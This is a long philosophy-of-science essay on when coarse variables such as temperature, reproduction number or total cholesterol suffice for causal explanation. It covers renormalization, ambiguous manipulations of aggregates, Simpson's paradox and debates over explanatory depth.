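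We can leave out how infectiousness varies among residents without changing the 94 per cent, but we can't leave out how susceptibility varies. Suppose that half the residents are three times as susceptible as the other half, with the reproduction number still 3. If z is the final share infected, the more susceptible half escape infection with probability e^(−4.5z) and the others with probability e^(−1.5z), and z falls to about 85 per cent.

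### Separation of scales

One reason some systems let us ignore fine detail is that small, fast processes often finish before large, slow ones get going. A molecule in ordinary air collides with others several billion times a second, and these collisions quickly scramble most of the detail in the molecules' initial arrangement. But collisions don't change the total mass, momentum or energy of the molecules involved, so the amounts in a region change only as they move between regions, which takes longer. This is why physicists can describe a flowing gas by its density, velocity and temperature at each point.

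In 1999 the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, whom Woodward quotes, described a simple computer model that produces realistic fluid flow although it leaves out nearly everything about real molecules. If such models didn't work, they wrote, we would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer, a situation they called "model chaos". In their view, we avoid this because natural processes occur at separate scales of length, time and energy.

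Separation of scales isn't guaranteed. Woodward notes that some outcomes may depend on a very large number of details that no small set of variables can summarize. We can't explain such outcomes with a coarse variable.

### Averaging

Another reason is that the peculiarities of many small contributions tend to cancel out. According to the *central limit theorem*, if we add up many independent quantities of the same kind with finite variance, the distribution of the total approaches a bell curve, which depends only on its mean and variance.

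For example, suppose that two particles hop along a line according to different rules:

- Particle A moves two places right with probability 1/4, moves two places left with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays put.
- Particle B moves two places right with probability 1/3 and otherwise moves one place left.

Both rules have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, but A's hops are symmetrical and B's are lopsided. The usual measure of lopsidedness is *skewness*, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The skewness is 0 for A and about 0.71 for B.

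After n independent hops, the average cubed deviation of B's position is n times what it was for one hop. The variance is also n times larger, so the standard deviation is √n times larger and its cube n√n times larger. The skewness of the position is therefore

(n/(n√n)) × 0.71 = 0.71/√n

After 100 hops this is 0.07, and after 10,000 it is 0.007. By then the positions of both particles have almost the same bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of about 141 places. To explain how far such particles typically spread, we need the variance of a hop and the number of hops, but not the rule.

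Very uneven contributions need a larger group to average out. With a reproduction number of 3, the number of people each case infects has a skewness of about 0.58 under a Poisson distribution and 5.0 under a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.16. The skewness of the total number infected by a group of independent cases falls below 0.1 once the group has more than about 33 cases under the Poisson distribution, but about 2,500 under the negative binomial. This is one reason superspreading matters so much at the start of an outbreak, when there are few cases.

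With heavy enough tails, averaging doesn't work. Suppose the chance of a value above x is 1/√x. Among 100 such values we expect one above 10,000, which adds more than 100 to their average. Among 10,000 values we expect one above 100 million, which adds more than 10,000. The average keeps growing as we collect more values, and a single one of them may largely determine it. In a system like this, we can't ignore the individual parts just because there are many of them.

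### Renormalization and universality

Physicists have a general method, *renormalization*, for finding which details matter at large scales. They replace small groups of parts with single larger units, rescale the result to compare it with the original, and repeat. They call features that grow with each round *relevant*, because these matter at large scales, and features that shrink *irrelevant*.

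We can do this with the hopping particles by combining two successive hops into one in each round and dividing its length by √2, which keeps the variance the same. Combining two hops doubles the mean, so after the division it is √2 times as large as before. Skewness falls by a factor of √2, as calculated above. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve, halves.

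| Property of a hop | Change in one round | Change after ten rounds (1,024 hops) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | × 1.41 | × 32 |
| Variance | × 1 | × 1 |
| Skewness | × 0.71 | ÷ 32 |
| Excess kurtosis | × 0.5 | ÷ 1,024 |

A slight tendency to drift in one direction, too small to notice in a few hops, will therefore eventually dominate, while the differences between rules A and B disappear. Physicists call it *universality* when systems that differ in detail behave the same way at large scales.

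Universality also occurs where simple averaging fails. At a fluid's critical point, a specific temperature and pressure, the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. Near this point, the fluid contains patches of higher and lower density of every size, so they don't average out at any scale below the largest. Magnets behave similarly near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. The fluctuations in some magnets and fluids follow the same statistics, even though a magnet's atoms are fixed in a crystal and a fluid's molecules move freely. Renormalization explains this by showing that the equations for both become the same after enough rounds of coarse-graining.

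Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured how quickly details lose their importance. They took a particle like the ones above, whose seven parameters set the probabilities of staying put or hopping up to three places either way. For each combination of parameters, they calculated how much a small change would alter the observed positions. After one step, all seven parameters mattered equally. As the number of steps grew, the combinations that set the total number of particles and the drift became easier to detect. The combination that sets the rate of spreading slowly became harder to detect, and those that set the skewness, the kurtosis and so on did so much faster.

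They found a similar pattern in a standard 13-parameter model of a magnet, on a grid of 64 by 64 sites. When they looked only at every second site, then at half of those, and so on, two combinations of parameters kept nearly all their influence. One was the distance from the critical temperature and the other was the external magnetic field. The influence of the other combinations shrank at every stage.

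Machta and colleagues report that models from other fields, including one of chemical signalling in cells, have a similar structure, even where nobody knows how to apply renormalization. In such models, the least important combinations of parameters can matter 100,000 times less than the most important one. This hierarchy depends on what scientists observe, and it may not appear if they design experiments to measure one parameter at a time.

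This result differs slightly from conditional irrelevance because it concerns a system's parameters, which describe the rules it follows, such as the probability of each hop. Conditional irrelevance usually concerns the system's state, such as where each particle is. *Invariance before structure* (2026), a paper on machine learning, distinguishes parameter-space compression from state-space compression. A system can allow one without the other. The rule of the Game of Life never changes, for instance, but the state of the grid can still determine whether a glider survives.

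It is unclear how far these methods reach beyond physics. In the volume edited by Robertson and Wilson, Harjit Bhogal notes that physicists have worked out renormalization explanations for very few cases, and doubts that anyone will find one for equations such as those that describe predators and prey. Bhogal also argues that explaining each large-scale regularity separately would not explain why there are so many of them. If a coin landed heads 100 times in a row, a separate physical explanation of each toss would still leave the run looking like a coincidence. Bhogal's point is fair when the question is why there are so many regularities, but someone who wants to know whether a particular summary is safe to use needs an explanation of the specific regularity it relies on.

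### Do minimal models explain?

A *minimal model* leaves out or falsifies nearly all the details of a real system and still reproduces some of its behavior. For example, Goldenfeld and Kadanoff described a computer model of fluids in which particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to a few simple rules. Even so, as in a real fluid, the speed of the simulated flow across a pipe follows a parabola that peaks in the middle.

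Philosophers disagree about why such a model explains anything about water. One answer is that it shares the features of water that matter. In both, particles affect only their neighbors, and collisions conserve momentum. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) that this answer is inadequate because it doesn't explain why these features matter and the others don't. They think the explanation comes from showing, by renormalization or a similar method, that the other details are irrelevant. This places water and the model in the same *universality class*, the set of systems with the same large-scale behavior.

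In a 2015 reply to Batterman and Rice, Marc Lange objects that belonging to the same universality class is a symmetrical relation. If it lets the model explain the behavior of water, it should also let water explain the behavior of the model, which seems wrong. He also argues that membership in a universality class is itself a feature the two systems share, so Batterman and Rice's account risks becoming the shared-features account they reject.

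Lange's first objection seems right about explanations of a single system. To explain why particle B has typically spread about 14 places after 100 hops, we cite the variance of its hops (√(100 × 2) ≈ 14). Particle A has the same spread, but that doesn't explain B's. Batterman and Rice's view is more plausible when we want to explain why A and B behave alike, because then we have to show that the difference in skewness fades. Woodward's position on gases is closer to Lange's. He argues that a model based on Newton's laws can help to explain how a real gas behaves only because it shares some general features with the quantum laws that the gas obeys.

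### Stability

A coarse variable can make all the detail irrelevant under current conditions but predict poorly when those conditions change. *Stability* is the degree to which a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) defines a background condition as any circumstance about which the values of the cause and the effect give no information. For example, whether a car's accelerator pedal is connected to the engine is a background condition for the claim that pressing the pedal makes the car speed up.

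Stability and conditional irrelevance can occur separately. In the lift, the individual weights are irrelevant once the total is known, but the 600-kilogram limit holds only until an engineer resets it. By contrast, extra passengers make an overload more likely in almost every lift, although the individual weights always matter. The reproduction number has the same weakness as the 600-kilogram limit. The 94 per cent figure holds only if people keep behaving as they did at the start, and it will be too high if they stay at home once they hear of deaths.

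Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two ways one causal claim can be more stable than another. One is *breadth*, or holding in more circumstances. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, such as bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping is true only where people can afford to jump and have somewhere to do it. The claim that it causes risk-taking is broader and explains more, because it is true wherever there is any risk to take. In this case, describing the effect more coarsely makes the claim more stable.

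Statistics may not distinguish a gene for risk-taking from a gene for bungee-jumping. If everyone with the gene happened to live next to a bungee-jumping site, the gene might predict bungee-jumping as reliably as risk-taking. The claim about bungee-jumping would still fail as soon as some of them moved away.

The other way is *guidance*, which means stating the conditions on which the relationship depends. For example, "Pressing the pedal makes the car speed up if the pedal is connected to the engine" is true of no more cars than the same claim without the condition, but it helps a driver know what to check when the car doesn't speed up. Similarly, a reproduction number of 3 leads to 94 per cent of people being infected if they are equally susceptible, mix at random and don't change their behavior. Stating these conditions doesn't make the relationship hold in more epidemics, but it helps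 epidemiologists know when to expect a different figure.

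## When changing an aggregate has no single effect

An *aggregate* is a coarse-grained variable that adds up or averages its components. The total weight in a lift is an aggregate that affects the lift in the same way however it is divided among the passengers. Total cholesterol is also an aggregate, but its effect on the heart depends on which kinds of cholesterol make it up.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use a simplified version of this case. They suppose two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Each is either low or high. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. In their invented population, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, and the two are independent.

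| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, to medium. The patient's chance of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high. Spirtes and Scheines call this an *ambiguous manipulation* because "set total cholesterol to medium" doesn't specify the levels of LDL and HDL, and the risk depends on those levels rather than on the total.

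Researchers who measure only total cholesterol and heart disease would find that the chance of disease among people at medium is

(0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.61

The risk in the whole population is 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.3 ≈ 0.48, so medium cholesterol, with an average risk of 0.61, looks dangerous. But no individual at medium has a risk of 0.61. The 73 per cent with high LDL have a risk of 0.8, and the 27 per cent with high HDL have a risk of 0.1. Moving someone to medium could therefore leave them far above the population's risk or far below it.

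### Why a randomised trial doesn't reveal the problem

Randomised trials are the usual remedy when observational data are misleading. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people with high total cholesterol, each with a 0.3 chance of heart disease. They randomly assign half to a diet that lowers LDL but doesn't change HDL, and everyone on the diet ends up with medium total cholesterol. About 300 of the 1,000 people in the control group develop heart disease, compared with about 100 of the 1,000 on the diet. The researchers conclude that lowering total cholesterol from high to medium prevents two-thirds of cases.

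A second team runs the same trial with a diet that lowers HDL instead. Its participants also move from high to medium, and about 800 of the 1,000 on the diet develop heart disease.

Neither team has made a mistake in running its trial. Randomisation ensures that the people on the diet are similar to those off it, but it doesn't vary how the diet lowers cholesterol. If the first team repeats its trial with ten times as many people, it will get the same answer with more confidence. Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in such a trial would indicate that the result depends on how the researchers changed the total. They suggest that such hidden ambiguity may explain why some experiments fail to replicate or disagree with observational studies.

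They list several better answers to the question of what happens when someone sets total cholesterol to medium:

- Give the whole range of effects, which here means a chance of either 0.1 or 0.8.
- Assign a probability to each way of reaching medium, and average. If the probability of raising HDL is p, the chance of heart disease is 0.8 − 0.7p, or 0.45 when p is a half.
- Answer "can't tell".

The average is useful if there is evidence about which methods people will use. Without such evidence, 0.45 is little better than a guess, and it does not show that one method is eight times as dangerous as the other.

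### When the total is enough

Spirtes and Scheines then change the chances of heart disease and keep everything else the same. They also include another illness, Disease 1, which depends only on HDL.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease (revised) | Chance of Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.3 | 0.9 |
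| High | High | High | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Both ways of reaching medium now give the same chance of heart disease, 0.3, so setting the total to medium has a *determinate* effect on it. The detail is conditionally irrelevant to heart disease, as the passengers' individual weights are to the lift. But the chance of Disease 1 at medium is still either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the detail. The same aggregate can therefore have a determinate effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another.

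Researchers can sometimes detect ambiguity without measuring the components. Here they can use Disease 1, because it carries information about HDL. People at medium who have Disease 1 mostly have high HDL. With the original chances of heart disease, 36 per cent of them have heart disease, compared with 77 per cent of people at medium without Disease 1. With the revised chances, the figure is 30 per cent in both groups. This test works only if Disease 1 doesn't itself affect the heart, which Spirtes and Scheines assume. It also needs a measurable effect of one of the components, which many studies won't have.

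The effect in the revised table is determinate only because two separate probabilities are equal. This may look like a coincidence, but sometimes there is a reason for such an equality. For example, a lift's cable carries the sum of the passengers' weights, so each kilogram adds the same load whichever passenger it belongs to. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that such equalities do not occur by coincidence, and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax this assumption to allow for determinate effects.

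### Years of schooling and other totals

Many of the quantities that economists study are totals whose parts probably have different effects. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out what follows for the linear case. Suppose that one unit of component 1 raises an outcome by 1, one unit of component 2 raises it by 2, and the total is their sum. If a policy raises the total by one unit, made up of d units of component 1 and 1 − d units of component 2, its effect is

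d × 1 + (1 − d) × 2 = 2 − d

Raising the total by one unit has an effect of 2 if the whole increase comes from component 2, and 1 if it all comes from component 1. If the policy instead adds two units of component 1 and removes one of component 2, the effect is 0, although both components are beneficial.

The effect of a simple total is the same for every policy only if all its components have the same effect per unit. Tsao and colleagues call the general version of this condition *proportional aggregation* (unrelated to Yablo's proportionality). For schooling, it would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises later wages as much as an extra year of high school, which they consider a very strong assumption.

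Economists can rarely randomise schooling, so they often look for an *instrument*, something that changes the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used the quarter of the year in which people were born, which affects how much schooling they have had when they are allowed to leave. An instrument also changes the components in particular proportions. If it raises components 1 and 2 equally, the estimate is 1.5, which is correct only for policies that also raise them equally. Tsao and colleagues show that the error for other policies has no upper limit. By the same reasoning, an estimate based on people who stayed a little longer at the end of high school gives little guidance about the effect of kindergarten.

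Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) examine a similar problem in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, using data on children's activities outside school. One child might only do homework, while another does music and sports. The second child does one more activity, but no homework. Comparing them is a poor guide to the effect of adding an activity, because the comparison also includes the effect of dropping one. Randomly assigning children to one activity or two doesn't prevent such comparisons.

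Caetano and colleagues found that some estimates of the effect of extra activity time gave at least 30 to 40 per cent of their weight to comparisons in which some activity decreased. When they excluded these comparisons, the estimated effects on children's noncognitive skills roughly doubled in size. So the problem can be large, at least in this dataset. The correction required a record of each activity, so a study that recorded only total hours could not have made it.

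### Confounding that depends on the method

A *confounder* is a common cause of a treatment and an outcome. For example, low air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that for aggregates, whether confounding appears can depend on how someone changes the total, although we usually assume that a confounder is present or absent regardless of what an experimenter does.

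They imagine two identical shops that each sell two products. Suppose the products cost £1 and £5, and daily sales of each average 100 items and vary independently by the same amount. On an average day, a shop sells 200 items for £600. On days when it sells 220, the extra 20 are on average split evenly between the products, and revenue is 110 × £1 + 110 × £5 = £660. In the shop's records, each extra item therefore goes with an extra £3.

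The owner of shop A raises total sales to 220 by imitating those days, selling about 110 of each product. Revenue rises to £660, as one would predict from the records. The owner of shop B advertises only the £5 product until total sales reach 220. Revenue rises to 100 × £1 + 120 × £5 = £700, an increase of £5 for each extra item.

When records suggest £3 and an experiment yields £5, the natural conclusion is that some confounder distorted the records. But nothing outside the shop affects both total sales and revenue. The equation that fits shop B's experiment is

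revenue = £5 × total sales − £4 × sales of the £1 product

Sales of the £1 product are part of total sales, but they also act as the confounder, because they vary with the total in the records and stay the same in the experiment. Aggregation has created confounding that doesn't exist between the individual products and their revenues.

Aggregation can also hide a real confounder. Suppose a promotion now adds a second item at half price to every full-price sale. It is a confounder because it both increases full-price sales and brings in revenue from half-price ones. In the records, an extra full-price item goes with £1.50 or £7.50 of revenue, depending on the product, or £4.50 on average. Without the promotion, an extra full-price item would bring in only £1 or £5. An owner who increases full-price sales of both products equally will gain £3 per item and may notice the discrepancy. But an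 owner who sells seven more of the £5 product for each extra £1 product will gain (£1 + 7 × £5)/8 = £4.50 per item. This matches the records, so the promotion appears to have no influence. Zhu and colleagues show that such a match is impossible if the two products have the same full price.

The proposed default is to change an aggregate as the owner of shop A does, by reproducing the mix of components that normally occurs at the chosen value. If nothing confounds the detailed variables, the effect of this *natural* intervention can be estimated directly from the observational data. Setting cholesterol to medium in this way would mean giving 73 per cent of people high LDL and 27 per cent high HDL, resulting in a risk of 0.61.

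One drawback is that no doctor would want to do this. Another is that the answer changes with the population. If 40 per cent of people had high HDL and 20 per cent had high LDL, instead of the reverse, the natural intervention would give a risk of 0.29, although cholesterol would affect each person's heart in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues note that this difficulty does not arise for gases at equilibrium. Whether physicists set a gas's volume or merely observe it, the molecules end up with the same distribution over the detailed states compatible with that volume, because molecular collisions produce that distribution. No comparable process redistributes a shop's sales between its products, or a patient's cholesterol between HDL and LDL.

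### Whether the aggregate is a cause at all

Nobody can change a total without changing at least one of its parts. So if the two diets don't count as proper interventions on total cholesterol because they affected the heart through LDL and HDL and not only through the total, then nothing could count as an intervention on total cholesterol, or on the total weight in a lift.

Requiring that an intervention change only the total doesn't help either. Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action counts as a manipulation of one variable depends on which other variables we use to describe the system. Three accurate descriptions of Shop B imply three different effects. Its owner described it by total sales and sales of the £1 product, so changing only the total means selling more of the £5 product, which brings in £5 per extra item. If we use total sales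 and sales of the £5 product instead, changing only the total brings in £1 per extra item. If we use total sales and average price, it brings in £3, as might happen if the shop opened a branch where customers bought the two products in the same proportions.

Caetano and colleagues conclude that an aggregate doesn't cause anything and only summarises components that do. Tsao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues accept that an aggregate has effects, but define them relative to a way of changing the components. The relative view seems better because it covers both the lift, where every way of changing the components gives the same result, and cholesterol, where the result depends on the way chosen. On this view, "medium cholesterol gives a 0.1 chance of heart disease" is incomplete without "if the LDL is what we lower".

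### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Two better-known problems also involve combining unlike things, but they have different remedies. In *Simpson's paradox*, a pattern that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups. In 1986, Charig and colleagues reported the success rates of two kidney stone treatments.

| | Open surgery | Removal through a small puncture |
|---|---|---|
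| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All stones | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Open surgery succeeded more often than the puncture for both small and large stones, but less often overall, because surgeons used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. If each treatment had been used on the same mix of small and large stones as in all 700 patients, open surgery would have succeeded in about 83 per cent of cases and the puncture in about 78 per cent.

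The overall figures are sometimes better than the figures for the separate groups. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) contrasts kidney stones with a case in which the groups are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who end up with the same blood pressure leaves out part of its benefit, which the overall figures include. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) treats a reversal as sufficient evidence of confounding, but this holds only when the groups exist before the treatment, as with the size of a stone.

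The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring a relationship among individuals from a relationship among groups. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used figures from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten or over, 9.9 per cent of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of those born in the United States. Foreign birth and illiteracy were therefore positively correlated (0.118). But across the 48 states, the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate people were negatively correlated (−0.526). Both correlations can hold if immigrants tended to settle in states where most other people could read.

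More information solves both of these problems. A randomised trial would give the two kidney treatments a similar mix of stones, and individual census records show which people were illiterate. Neither remedy works for cholesterol, because even if researchers knew everyone's HDL and LDL and every probability in the table, the effect of setting the total to medium would still be either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how they did it.

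### Changing the aggregate in another way

Researchers who report the effect of an aggregate should therefore state how they changed it, then change it another way and compare the results. For cholesterol, randomly assigning people to either diet would reveal the ambiguity, which a trial of only one diet can't do.

A test that changes an aggregate in two ways needs to change different components each time. Two diets that both lower total cholesterol by lowering LDL will give similar results, but those results don't show what happens when a diet lowers HDL. Different ways of changing a share or an average are especially easy to confuse. For example, the share of one kind of text in a language model's training data rises whether developers add more of that text or remove other text.

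Researchers should also compare the two ways of changing the aggregate on similar people. Different instruments often give different estimates because they affect different people, some of whom benefit more than others. Tsao and colleagues note that differences among the aggregate's components can also produce different estimates, even if everyone responds identically. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people from a single group to one way or the other.

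When two ways of changing a total have the same effect, this is stronger evidence that all ways do if the total has few components. Suppose the outcome depends linearly on two components. If two different ways of raising their total by one unit have the same effect, the components must have equal effects per unit, so every other way will have that effect too. With three components, two ways can agree while a third differs. Suppose one unit of each component raises the outcome by 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Adding one unit of the second component raises the outcome by 2, and so does adding half a unit of each of the others, but adding one unit of the first raises it by only 1. In general, researchers need to test k sufficiently different ways of changing a linear total of k components to rule out ambiguity. They can't test every way of changing a total with thousands of components, so they need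 some reason to expect the components to act alike. For the total weight in a lift, the reason is that the cable carries every kilogram in the same way.

If different ways of changing an aggregate have different results, the aggregate may still be useful to people who always change it the same way. A clinic that prescribes only an LDL-lowering diet can track its patients' progress by total cholesterol. Anyone who gives general advice should instead tell people to lower their LDL, the component that matters.

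## Whether a coarse explanation can be better than a detailed one

Imagine a being that can follow every molecule in the heated gas under the piston and calculate as much as it likes. To explain why the gas expanded, it could cite the rise in temperature, as we do, or the position and speed of each molecule. Would it have any reason to prefer the temperature? Philosophers have given three answers:

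- No. Coarse explanations are better only for people, who can't handle the detail.
- It could use either. The temperature is no worse, because the molecular detail is irrelevant to the volume once the temperature is fixed.
- Yes. The temperature is a better explanation in itself, even for a being without our limits.

Physicists can keep citing temperature under all three answers. The answers differ on whether more data and faster computers would ever make a detailed explanation better than the coarse one.

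### Better only because we are limited

Hitchcock and Woodward's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003) proposed that an explanation is deeper if it lets us answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Franklin-Hall argues that, by this standard, high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished" compared with detailed ones. Suppose a car sped up because the driver pressed the pedal. We can work out from this what would have happened if the driver hadn't pressed it. An account of the fuel line, cylinders and gears lets us work that out too, and also what would have happened if somebody had cut the fuel line.

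One reply is that coarse explanations contain information that detailed ones lack. Woodward wrote in 2003 that a molecule-by-molecule calculation of a gas's pressure doesn't show when the pressure would have been different, whereas the gas law does. Weslake replies in *Explanatory Depth* (2010) that the laws of molecular motion also give the pressure for every other starting arrangement of the molecules. Anyone with those laws and enough computing power could therefore answer any question that can be answered with the gas law. Woodward now agrees that the detailed explanation lacks no information that the gas law contains.

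That seems to leave only our limits. Nobody can calculate exchange rates from physics, so economists use coarser variables.

Bhogal, in *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance*, thinks this must be incomplete. The eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. Philip Kitcher, whom Bhogal cites, argues that a physical account of every one of those births would not advance our understanding, even if we could take it all in. An evolutionary explanation does much better. Natural selection tends to produce equal numbers of males and females at maturity, and more boys die young, so more boys have to be born.

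Kitcher's example is persuasive, but it compares the evolutionary explanation with a bare record of what happened. We can't tell from the record whether boys would still have outnumbered girls if some conceptions had gone differently, or if boys and girls had been equally likely to die young, so it does badly by the what-if standard too. A fairer comparison would be with a physical theory from which someone could calculate the sex ratio under other conditions. It isn't obvious that a person who could use such a theory would understand less than the biologist. Arbuthnot's births show that a mass of detail may fail to explain anything, but it is harder to conclude from them that detail makes an explanation worse.

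### No worse when the detail is irrelevant

Woodward defends the middle answer. Where conditional irrelevance holds, adding the detail explains nothing more about the explanandum, so it is too strong to call coarse explanations "uniformly impoverished", at least once we have decided what to explain. But Woodward doesn't claim that an explanation citing temperature would be better than the full molecular explanation, if somebody produced it.

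Woodward denies that choosing a coarse explanation is merely a matter of convenience. Our limits give us a reason to look for a summary, but whether we find one depends on the system. He also expects some coarse explanations to be worse than detailed ones. For example, he thinks an explanation of behavior that combines psychology with facts about the brain will often be better than a purely psychological one.

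What if the detail is relevant but nobody can use it? Here Woodward relies on his restriction to explanations that someone can actually exhibit. He gives two reasons for refusing to rank imaginary ones:

- We have no reliable intuitions about them. Nobody knows what a particle-physics explanation of a financial market would look like, and scientific practice gives no guidance on whether it would be better than an economic one.
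- The same argument would discredit standards that everyone accepts. Scientists prefer theories that predict better and have fewer adjustable parameters. An ideal physics might beat every economic theory on both counts, but these would still be sensible standards for choosing between two economic theories.

If we compare only explanations we can produce, a detailed explanation that nobody could produce in 1950 might enter the comparison today, although nothing about the system has changed. This isn't a problem for Woodward in the gas example, because he thinks temperature would do equally well even if somebody produced a molecular explanation. But when we can't obtain relevant detail, the restriction gives us a good reason to use the coarse explanation. It doesn't give us a reason to think that explanation is as good as the detailed one we can't produce.

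The car raises a further difficulty, because the position of the pedal doesn't summarise the parts of the engine in the way that temperature summarises the motion of the molecules. Even with the pedal down, the state of the fuel line affects whether the car speeds up. Franklin-Hall therefore separates two comparisons. One is between coarser and finer descriptions of the same feature, such as "over 30 miles an hour" and "50 miles an hour". The other is between an explanation that treats a mechanism as a *black box*, citing only what goes in and what comes out, and one that describes the inside. Conditional irrelevance helps with speeds and temperatures, but it helps with black boxes, which many explanations in biology and social science contain, only if we add a condition such as "while the engine is working".

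### Removing what makes no difference

If irrelevant detail is a defect, a coarse explanation can be better because it has less irrelevant detail. Michael Strevens developed this idea in his 2008 book *Depth*. In Bhogal's summary of the method, we start with physical facts and laws that together entail the event we want to explain. We then remove or weaken the facts one at a time, as long as what remains still entails the event. The facts left when we can go no further are the ones that made a difference, and they explain the event.

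Suppose a 10-gram object moving at 2 metres per second knocks over a domino. Its momentum is 20 gram-metres per second, and any momentum above 15 would have been enough. We can therefore replace the exact mass and speed with "a momentum of more than 15". That description also covers a 20-gram object moving at 1 metre per second, which would have knocked the domino over too. The method produces a coarse variable without referring to what people can calculate.

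In *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, Clarke (2015) suggests that mentioning a true detail that made no difference is a fault because it can convey a falsehood. Suppose Eve hallucinated because she took more than 1,000 milligrams of mescaline. If we say that she hallucinated because she took that much mescaline and is a lawyer, we imply that her profession had something to do with it. Clarke concludes that the longer explanation is incorrect, even though Eve is a lawyer.

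If an explanation mentions that a woman is a lawyer when her profession made no difference, we could correct it by leaving her profession out or by adding that it made no difference. Similarly, an unlimited being could list every molecule without misleading anybody if it also stated which differences among them affect the volume. The argument that irrelevant detail misleads therefore favours the coarse explanation only over detailed explanations that don't identify which details matter.

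Strevens's method also has trouble with coarse explanations that scientists regard as good. In Bhogal's example, a geneticist says that a batch of peas is smooth because both parent plants carried two copies of the gene variant for smoothness. But the parents' genes don't entail this outcome, because a mutation could still have made the peas wrinkled. Some molecular facts ensured that no mutation occurred, so they made a difference to the outcome. Strevens's method seems to require the explanation to include these facts, but geneticists leave them out.

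Bhogal's remedy is to let difference-making come in degrees, so that an explanation needs to cite only the facts that make enough of a difference. He argues that this requires probabilities over the physically possible states, even if physics is deterministic. This treatment of the peas seems reasonable, but it concedes that a coarse explanation can be good while leaving out something relevant, and it requires a standard for how much difference is enough.

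### Gases that could not exist

Weslake agrees that coarse explanations carry no extra information, but he argues that they have the advantage of applying to more possible situations. He calls this *abstraction* and counts it as one dimension of explanatory depth. For example, an explanation that cites the gas law and the temperature applies to a vast number of molecular arrangements, while one that lists the exact position and speed of every molecule applies only to gases in that arrangement. Fundamental physics still does better on other dimensions, such as how widely its laws hold.

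The unlimited being could reply by listing every molecular arrangement that would give the same pressure and saying that the gas was in one of them. This enormous "or" statement seems to apply to exactly as many gases as the coarse explanation does.

Weslake answers that the gas law doesn't depend on whether molecules obey quantum or Newtonian mechanics. Real molecules obey quantum mechanics, so a purely Newtonian gas is physically impossible. The gas-law explanation would still apply to such a gas, but the list of quantum arrangements would not. The coarse explanation is therefore more abstract than even the longest list.

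Woodward finds this unconvincing. We can also imagine a world in which little men push molecules around so that they obey the gas law, but it is hard to see how that possibility could deepen our explanation of a real gas. Woodward thinks Weslake has noticed something true but misdescribed it, because what matters is which general features of quantum mechanics the gas law depends on, not whether the law would also hold in impossible worlds.

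Woodward seems right about this. Weslake also concedes that some coarse explanations cover no impossible systems, and that these are no better than the corresponding list. Weslake's other evidence comes from scientists' attitudes. For example, the chemist Roald Hoffmann has claimed that rough qualitative models aid understanding in a way that precise computations don't. But Hoffmann was describing human understanding, so human limits might also explain why rough models help.

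### Causal economy

Franklin-Hall thinks interventionism should be replaced because it leads to the conclusion that physics always explains best, which she doesn't want to accept. Her paper *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation* starts from the Hermann grid, a pattern of black squares on white in which most people see grey smudges where the white lines cross. In the classic explanation, which some vision scientists dispute, light on one part of the retina reduces the response of cells nearby. Cells that correspond to a crossing have bright neighbours on four sides instead of two, so they respond less and the crossing looks darker. This explanation treats each cell as a black box. Textbooks leave out the chemistry inside the cells, and nobody objects that the explanation is incomplete.

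On her account, the best explanation gives the most *delivery* for its *cost*. The cost is how much the explanation says, measured by the number of possible worlds it rules out. To find the delivery, we imagine many slightly altered versions of what led up to the event and count those in which the event still happens. Then we make the cited causes occur in every version and count again. The delivery is the increase between the two counts.

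Her own example is a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ball ends up at the bottom in 600 of 1,000 altered versions. We can measure how much is ruled out in *bits*, where ruling out half the possibilities counts as one bit, ruling out half of the remainder counts as another, and so on.

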